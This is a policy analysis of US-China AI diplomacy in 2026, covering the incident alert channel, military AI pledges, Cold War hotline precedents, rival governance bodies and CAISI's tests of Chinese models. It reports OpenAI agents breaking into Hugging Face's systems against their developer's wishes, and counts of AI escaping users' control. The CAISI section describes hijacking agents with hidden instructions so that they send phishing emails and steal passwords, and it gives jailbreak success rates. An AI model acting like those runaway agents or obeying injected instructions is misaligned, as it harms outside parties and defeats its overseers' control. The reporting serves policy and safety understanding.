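A promise that nothing enforces can still be believable when the speaker has no reason to lie. Neither Xi nor any American president wants to let a computer, or anyone else, start a nuclear war. Xi has spent years tightening his personal control over the Chinese military. This makes the nuclear promise credible, but it also suggests that both countries would have behaved the same way without the promise. Bessent made a similar argument about Shenzhen, telling CNBC that competition would not affect the understanding. That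 is plausible for the decision to start a war, but much less so for individual strikes, where a faster weapon can win the battle.

The best argument for the pledges is that requiring people to approve major actions slows events in a crisis and gives leaders time to call each other. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame set in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A known rule also gives officials on each side something to cite when their own generals ask for more automation.

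The pledges could also make an accident look more like a deliberate attack. Suppose that in a tense year there is a 2% chance that a weapon attacks by mistake, and a 2% chance that a government orders a limited attack and then denies it. A country that comes under attack should consider the two explanations equally likely. If human control cuts the chance of a mistake to 0.2%, the total chance of an attack falls from about 4% to about 2.2%, but an attack that does happen is ten times as likely to be deliberate as accidental. A government whose drone malfunctioned might also prefer to say nothing, because admitting the malfunction would mean admitting that it had broken its pledge.

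Human control would still be worthwhile in this example because it nearly halves the number of attacks. But it would work better alongside a trusted way to explain accidents and a rule that treats prompt admission more leniently than concealment. The two governments could give such explanations over the September line for AI incidents, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

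### Which promises could hold

Both countries gain by keeping human control over nuclear launches, and would probably do so even if the other cheated, because a machine that starts a war by mistake endangers its owner first. The nuclear promise is therefore more like the American advice on weapon locks than like a cap on missiles. With conventional weapons, each side has a reason to cheat. Each might accept drones slowed by human control if the other did too, but neither can check, and a cheater would gain most in the kind of war both are preparing for.

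There is no good evidence yet that either pledge has changed what a military does. American policy already required a human decision for nuclear use before the Lima pledge, and nobody outside China has shown that Beijing ever planned to remove humans from that decision. The Shenzhen pledge is too recent to judge. The first real sign of an effect would be a new Chinese regulation or a stricter American directive that cites it.

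Competition in autonomous weapons is speeding up, and the nuclear statement never covered these weapons. The Shenzhen understanding may not cover them either. These pledges blocked nothing that either military wanted to do, so they did not divert money into autonomous weapons. They serve only the least demanding aim a norm can have, which is avoiding an accidental war. They would serve it better if the two governments agreed on a short list of actions, such as attacking a warning satellite or a crewed warship, that always need a named officer's approval. Neither side could verify in advance that the other would follow the list, but after an incident each could ask the other who gave the order.

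## The 2026 US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Unlike the promises about hacking and military AI, this agreement requires neither government to give anything up. It is a confidence-building measure meant mainly to avoid an accidental war. Two months later, neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call.

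### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and there was no second meeting.

The idea came back under President Trump, when the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The prospect of such insight gives both governments a reason to talk even if they distrust each other.

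Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel on September 20, at talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

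Bessent told CNBC that He Lifeng had agreed to an emergency line. On September 24 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman declined to confirm it and told reporters to ask the responsible departments, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported. The commerce ministry said the same day that the New York meeting had included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel on September 26, after Xi's state visit to Washington. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

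In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said the Shenzhen summit would move the dialogue forward. But in AsiaOne's account of his interview after the summit, the main AI result was the understanding on military decisions, and the channel did not come up.

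Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent called their meetings "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). AsiaOne expects the two leaders to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce in Miami, but mentions no plans for AI.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

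The two governments published nearly identical texts in September, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. In both, the governments promise a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would meet again "by November", while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would meet "in November". In these texts, neither government promises to limit or test anything, or to report any particular kind of incident.

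The obvious difference between the two texts is that the American one uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the Chinese one uses "AI". The Korea Times reported that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake". He signed an order on September 29 to replace the term, according to a White House fact sheet. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but Chinese officials have not adopted the name.

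This ambiguity is mostly harmless, but an official in Beijing who receives an urgent message about an "SI incident" should not have to wonder whether it concerns a superintelligence or a faulty chatbot. The channel's protocol could prevent this confusion by specifying one term in each language.

### No new guardrails, but a phone line

On the morning of September 24, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) saw a gap between Trump's public posture and what American officials were negotiating.

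Trump's objection to guardrails conflicts less with setting up a phone line than it seems to. Guardrails in his sense restrict American companies, and he worried that new ones would make the United States lose its lead, but a phone line restricts no one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, drew the same distinction when he said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By the time of the Shenzhen summit, Trump was speaking of "minimum guardrails" without defining them.

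China's stated position goes further. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", Xinhua (2026) reported. When a reporter asked whether the new dialogue meant that China was adopting the American approach, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, but that China would keep talking to the United States too (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). A bilateral line commits neither government to the other's view of global rules, which probably explains why they could agree on it within a week.

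Some American companies wanted more. The day before the summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, which he had put last. Starting there is easier because alerts need no inspectors, but without inspectors neither government can check whether the other is reporting everything.

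### What a working channel needs

The table shows what officials had made public by late November.

| What the two sides have to settle | What is public |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Nothing |
| How serious it has to be | Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents, and the American proposal concerned threats to national security |
| Which offices send and receive messages | Nothing |
| How soon to report | Bessent wants prompt warnings, but has given no number of hours or days |
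| How to prove that a message is genuine | Nothing |
| Why anyone would admit a mistake | Nothing |

The two sides may have agreed on more in private. Bessent said in September that they still had to discuss protocols, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold AI safety talks again in Shenzhen in two months"). In November he still described the channel as something they were building, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said what should happen after an alert.

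"AI incident" is hard to define because it could mean a system that escapes its developer's control, a terrorist who uses a model to attack a water supply, or a military that acts on a machine's mistake. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?", 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, recounts a CNN report of the last kind. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst reportedly used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst saw that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

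Huxiu suggests that CNN's story, published two days before the New York talks, led to the channel. The story may have added urgency, but it cannot have started the process, because the governments had already agreed in May to discuss AI safety. The story also shows why the definition matters, since Washington might not report a mistake it caught in time, even though Beijing would want to know about it.

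If the threshold is too low, important messages will get lost among minor ones. Huxiu cites a British research group's count of 306 cases in July 2026 in which AI escaped its users' control. A rule requiring a message about each would have produced about ten a day. If the threshold is too high, or if each government decides for itself what is serious, the line may go unused when it is needed. Huxiu says that the main open dispute is over who decides, and that China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. An agreed list of examples would probably work better than a definition. It could include an AI system breaking into a hospital or power company in the other country, whether or not anyone intended it.

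The choice of offices also matters. Bessent runs the American side of the talks, and He Lifeng is responsible for China's economy. The Treasury can reach the president quickly, but it does not operate military AI and would be among the last to hear that a drone had malfunctioned. The Chinese foreign ministry's answer on September 24 suggests that responsibility is no clearer in Beijing. Each side needs an office staffed day and night with the authority to reply.

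A time limit for reporting an incident should allow for the sender not yet knowing its cause. Investigators may need weeks to find out why an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) did what it did, but a rival that sees an attack on its networks may respond within hours. The first message could therefore say only what happened and that the sender did not order it, with the explanation to follow.

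The receiver also has to know that the message is real. Voices and faces are easy to clone, and a false warning could itself do harm, for example by persuading a country to disconnect a working power station. Codes exchanged in advance through the embassies would help by proving who sent the message, though not that it was true.

The last item is the hardest. Suppose that a government suffers 2 units of harm if it admits an incident, through embarrassment and demands for compensation, and 10 if it conceals the incident and the other side finds out. It should admit the incident only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Because AI attacks are so hard to trace, the chance may well be lower. If the two governments agreed to treat prompt admissions leniently, so that admitting an incident caused only 1 unit of harm, the threshold would fall to 10%. American aviation has worked this way since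 the 1970s. Regulators generally do not punish pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days to a programme run by NASA.

### The Hugging Face case

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No government ordered the attack, and Bessent described it as a case of agents out of control. The attack would have been a good first test of the incident channel, but the channel did not exist at the time.

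A narrow definition of an international incident would exclude this case, because one American company's agents had attacked another American company. But Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face, and Beijing would have wanted to know whether anyone had tampered with those models. The agents' behaviour was also a warning about a kind of failure that could happen in China. A definition covering any AI system that breaks into outside networks against its developer's wishes would include the case.

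Whether the case was serious enough to report is debatable. As far as is publicly known, nobody died and no essential service failed. Bessent named rogue agents among the main risks the protocols should cover, which suggests the American side might have reported it. If the threshold were "a threat to national security", the case would be less likely to qualify.

OpenAI or Hugging Face would then have had to tell an American office, which would have told a Chinese one. The companies could easily take longer to tell the American office than that office would take to tell its Chinese counterpart. A time limit that starts when a government learns of an incident therefore does little unless companies also have a deadline.

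A Chinese recipient would have needed enough detail to look for the same agents on Chinese networks. Some of that detail would also reveal weaknesses that hackers could exploit, which is again the trade-off between transparency and security. The first warning could leave out most of the detail about weaknesses, and specialists could decide later what else to share.

OpenAI would have had the least reason to report the attack. Bessent blamed the company's management for it, not "a swarm of agents", and said that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. This seems fair, but if the safeguard is enforcement by the Department of Justice, a company that reports an accident also gives evidence against itself. A channel between governments will miss many incidents unless companies are required to report them or have some protection when they do.

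Some cross-border help took place without any channel. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked the company's requests for help defending itself. The company used an open Chinese model instead.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline was a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened at the end of August. They chose text because a translator can misunderstand speech and a leader can speak too hastily.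 Each government delivered the tapes for encoding its messages through its embassy in the other's capital, and operators tested the line every hour by sending passages from literature and other harmless texts.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that the Soviets would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. An AI channel has almost exactly the same purpose. The hotline worked in this case because the explanation was true and Johnson had every reason to give it. But it could not ensure that either side was honest. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan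 government had asked for the troops, which Carter considered a lie.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. That agreement is closer to the AI channel than the hotline is, because it defined what to report. But this was easier than defining an AI incident, since a nuclear explosion is hard to confuse with anything else.

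The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with less dramatic but frequent events. Soviet and American warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. Under the agreement, captains could not aim guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks and had to use agreed signals. Each navy had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises and report collisions through a named officer, the other country's naval attaché. The two navies also met every year to review complaints.

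American officials reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards, but the agreement didn't end them. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. It helped that sailors on both sides risked their lives in a collision, that the rules were specific enough for a captain to follow, and that the meetings continued even when relations were bad. An AI channel lacks the frequent contact the two navies had. American and Chinese engineers rarely see each other's accidents, and most work for companies rather than governments.

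### Lines that nobody answered

Washington and Beijing have a worse record of reaching each other in a crisis. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call for several days. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent about 12 hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's adviser on Asia, said that the hotlines with China rang endlessly in empty rooms. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, who declined.

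The problem was political rather than technical. Chinese officers can say little to foreigners until the party leadership decides on a position, so a quick answer may be impossible. Beijing also uses silence to show displeasure. It suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and restored them more than a year later. Some Chinese strategists also think a reliable crisis line would encourage the US to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China's coast.

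Contact has worked better when officials arranged it in advance. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart by phone to say that none was coming, and reached him again in January 2021.

This record suggests that the two governments should let the people who answer the AI line acknowledge a message without waiting for a political decision. They should also use the line for routine messages. If the offices exchanged a test message every day and a list of minor incidents every month, each would notice if the other went silent, and a call would not by itself signal a crisis.

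### Tighter chip controls in summit week

The US Commerce Department announced new limits on rented chips on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

On the pessimistic reading, Washington was asking for trust while making the dispute worse. Even before the new rule, a China Daily editorial of November 12, published on Sina, called the American position contradictory for promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so the Chinese side left Shenzhen further from getting them. Bessent told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes that will be reluctant to share anything that helps Chinese developers catch up.

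An optimist could point out that the meeting took place anyway. The two sides had kept chips out of the New York talks, and the editorial that criticized the controls also supported more dialogue. Rivals have negotiated during serious disputes before. On May 8, 1972, President Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Brezhnev still received Nixon in Moscow two weeks later, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement there.

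The evidence so far favours the optimistic reading, but only for talks. Beijing gives up little by attending a summit that also covers tariffs and farm exports. The real test would be an incident that happens while Beijing is angry about something else, when China has often stopped answering. The channel is also more fragile because it is part of the trade consultations, so a collapse of the tariff truce could end the AI talks too.

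Relaxing chip controls in exchange for safety commitments, as some people suggest, might well secure a stronger agreement on testing or limits, but it would be a poor way to obtain warnings. If Beijing received chips in return for reporting accidents, it could threaten to stop reporting them whenever it wanted more. Each side should warn the other about a runaway system because it wants to receive the same warnings.

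### Who would notice a missing message?

Both governments gain from receiving warnings, and from sending one when the other might mistake an accident for an attack. Neither gains much from reporting an embarrassing failure that the other would probably never trace. So the channel is likely to work best for incidents that could start a war, and worst for smaller ones from which both sides could learn how AI systems fail. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in their competition makes it hard for them to take strong action together.

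If one side doesn't report an incident, the channel gives the other no sign that anything is missing. The only real check on the promise to report is that the other side may learn of the incident from a victim, a security company, a journalist or a spy, as Beijing apparently learned about the cargo ship from CNN.

No one has reported any use of the channel, so there is no change in behaviour to measure yet. Any effect would have to be judged against the contact the two governments already have. Trump and Xi have met every few months in 2026, and Bessent can already contact He Lifeng. The channel will add something if it works faster and at a lower level than those relationships, and if it continues after these four people leave office.

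The dialogue has not slowed the rivalry and was never meant to. It prohibits nothing, so it has not pushed the competition into other areas either. Chip controls, military programmes and new models have continued on their own schedules. Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin after the Shenzhen summit, argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be a safety norm in the stronger sense and would impose costs on both countries' companies. Naming two offices and sending a first test message would be a more modest result for Miami, but enough to show that the September promise is real.

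## Competing rule-making by Washington and Beijing

The incident channel connects only the US and Chinese governments. Since 2023, the two have also been competing to lead other countries on AI rules. China wants a global system, centred on the United Nations, that promises developing countries a share of the technology. The United States rejects global governance of AI and wants its partners to build on American products. This competition could make AI safer if each side tried to outdo the other's precautions, but it could also just divide the world's AI customers between the two countries.

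### China's initiatives and its new organisation

President Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and for keeping them under human control. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

Premier Li Qiang followed in July 2025 with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposes building an international safety framework and helping developing countries design, use and govern AI. The plan calls AI an "international public good". Geopolitical Monitor thinks this phrase will appeal to countries wary of American dominance, but expects them to end up dependent on Chinese networks and data centres instead.

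Li also proposed a new international body. A Chinese official said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the agreement creating the body, now called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

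WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the 28 members other than China split all the places equally, each would get about 36 a year.

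WAICO's relationship to the UN is ambiguous. It is independent but promises to uphold the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But Beijing now hosts a forum where Washington has no vote. Xinhua's summaries of the agreement list goals such as "beneficial, safe and fair" AI but mention no inspections or limits on what developers may build.

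China's free models are probably a bigger attraction than the training places. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators, working with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, report that China's cabinet has ordered that an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" be built. They add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. If it did, countries that had built on those models would find that China controlled access to what they had treated as a public good.

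### The American offer

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan three days before China published its own. *AI's Great Power Paradox*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, counts only three substantive mentions of China in the US plan. But the plan opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also says that international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies have tried to shape those bodies' surveillance standards.

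The plan's main offer to other countries is a package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of American companies can propose to sell these together, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. A country that buys the whole package would find it expensive to switch to a Chinese supplier later. It would also get the safety filters that American developers build into their models, so American safety practices could spread without a treaty, but only as far as American sales.

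In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. A year later, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

Countries can accept both offers, and many would rather do that than choose. Indonesia and Brazil, for example, helped found WAICO and also buy American technology. In November 2026 Washington added chip licence requirements for both of them and three other countries. That can only have made the Chinese offer look better.

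### What both governments endorsed

At the first summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. In 2024 the United States and China each drafted a UN resolution and co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution concerned safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one concerned helping developing countries build their AI capacity. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote.

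| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Drafted | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Drafted |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
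| UN vote to appoint a scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | Against | For |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The clearest break came in Paris, where the United States refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that about 60 countries signed. Britain also refused, saying the text lacked clarity on global governance and did too little on security. A year later, 117 countries voted for the 40 scientists proposed for a UN panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. The American delegate called the panel an overreach.

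Washington and Beijing both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in the same month as the panel vote, which suggests that they are not drifting steadily apart. They probably endorsed it because it was voluntary and general. Both governments are most willing to sign texts that require little of them. The United States seems to object less to the word "safety" than to international institutions that might gain authority. China also dislikes outside authority, and it stayed out of the Seoul statement, which discussed risk thresholds for frontier models in detail.

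### Pakistan's warning at the Security Council

On September 23, 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, the Security Council heard from AI executives, scientists and governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both asked for shared reporting of incidents. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel, wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", as Roytburg reports.

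Pakistan's foreign minister agreed that keeping human judgment and control was the top priority. But Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned against letting safety measures become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

Iran, China and others made a similar demand when they sought looser export controls in return for an inspection protocol on biological weapons, and that demand contributed to the protocol's failure. Pakistan has a point, because a country that cannot buy chips or download a capable model gains little from an agreement on how to use them safely. But safety sometimes requires withholding a model from everyone, for example when it can help an amateur make a pathogen. A fair rule would set conditions for access, such as guarding data centres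 and screening users, and grant access to any country that met them. Neither government has offered such terms. Washington decides on chip licences case by case, and WAICO promises access without publishing safety conditions for it.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Extensive testing is easiest for companies that are already rich, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models.

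### What each country requires at home

China regulates AI services more tightly before launch than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and then register those services. Under the technical standard for these assessments, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. The model must answer at least 90% of a sample of these questions acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

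China's registration rules mostly concern what a chatbot says. A model could satisfy them while being very good at finding flaws in banking software, and they do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Chinese guidance has begun to address such dangers. The second version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, discusses loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it is voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also signed commitments to test their models for dangers and to be more open about safety.

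The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. An executive order of June 2, 2026, led to a voluntary framework for government review of these models, and officials presented it to leading companies in August but kept it private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish it. A secret framework can hardly serve as an international example, since nobody abroad can copy it or check whether companies follow it.

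On September 29, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House commitment to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) describes the result as continued self-regulation, and Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves". A July bill for federal oversight, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is not law.

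The binding American rules come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, to follow what they publish and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. The sponsors of three such state laws called the summer's incidents with runaway agents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). In December 2025, Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome.

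| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before a public launch | Registration and security assessment for many services | Voluntary federal review |
| Political content | Strict limits | No comparable rules |
| Catastrophic risks | Mostly voluntary guidance | State laws on disclosure, company policies |
| Reporting incidents | Network operators report serious cyber incidents, usually within hours | State deadlines of days |

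The two systems therefore have different gaps. Beijing can block a chatbot's launch but has focused on speech, while American states require companies to write about catastrophic risks but give no official the power to approve a model. Each government can truthfully say it requires something the other does not.

### Scoring both countries' companies by one method

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, has independent experts grade companies from both countries on the same indicators, including risk assessment, published safety policies and whistleblower protection. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Alibaba a D−. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek got a D. No company scored above a D on plans for controlling superintelligence.

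The gap in these grades is between three American companies and everyone else. On a scale where an A is worth about 4, Z.ai scored 1.12 and Meta 1.10. Z.ai and DeepSeek both failed in the July edition, but the indicators changed somewhat between editions, so only part of the rise in their scores may reflect better practice.

The index also favours managing risk through policies that companies publish voluntarily. Chinese companies have had less reason to write such policies because the state already tells them what to do. The institute acknowledged this in July. A company could also earn a good grade for a policy it later ignored. Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem, and the US government has run the best-known ones.

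### How the US government tests Chinese models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It took the CAISI name in June 2025 and has since become CAISSI, to fit the term "super intelligence". The 2025 Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence".

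In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It also tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated environment. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

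CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, though the underlying rates were fairly low. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Foreign users would therefore see much less of the censorship than Chinese users.

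The capability results depend on a statistical method borrowed from school examinations, which CAISI (2026) explains in its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. To express the gap as a delay, CAISI matched V4 to the American model with a similar score, GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

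DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months. The difference from CAISI's estimate came mostly from the choice of tasks. V4 scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests and within six on a well-known science test. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so a private test is a better check on what a model can do. But outsiders cannot examine its questions. CAISI's estimate also weights five domains equally, and the lag would shrink if mathematics counted for more.

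By the summer of 2026 the findings were less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working browser attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. In the joint British and American test that July, NIST found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks either. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

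### Measurement, competition or both?

The strongest evidence that CAISI has a competitive purpose comes from the US government itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that "American AI dominates". A neutral laboratory would not normally present its findings this way. CAISI tested for Communist Party narratives but not for equivalent American ones. According to NIST's list of its work, the models the centre has assessed by name since 2025 are Chinese, with American models used for comparison.

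Eric Hartford, an American developer who modifies open models, accused CAISI in 2025 of turning open research into a security scare. He pointed out that the evaluation had found no back doors or hidden spying in DeepSeek's files. That is correct, and people who run the model on their own computers send no data to China. But these points do not address the hijacking result, because a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email is a danger to its user wherever it runs.

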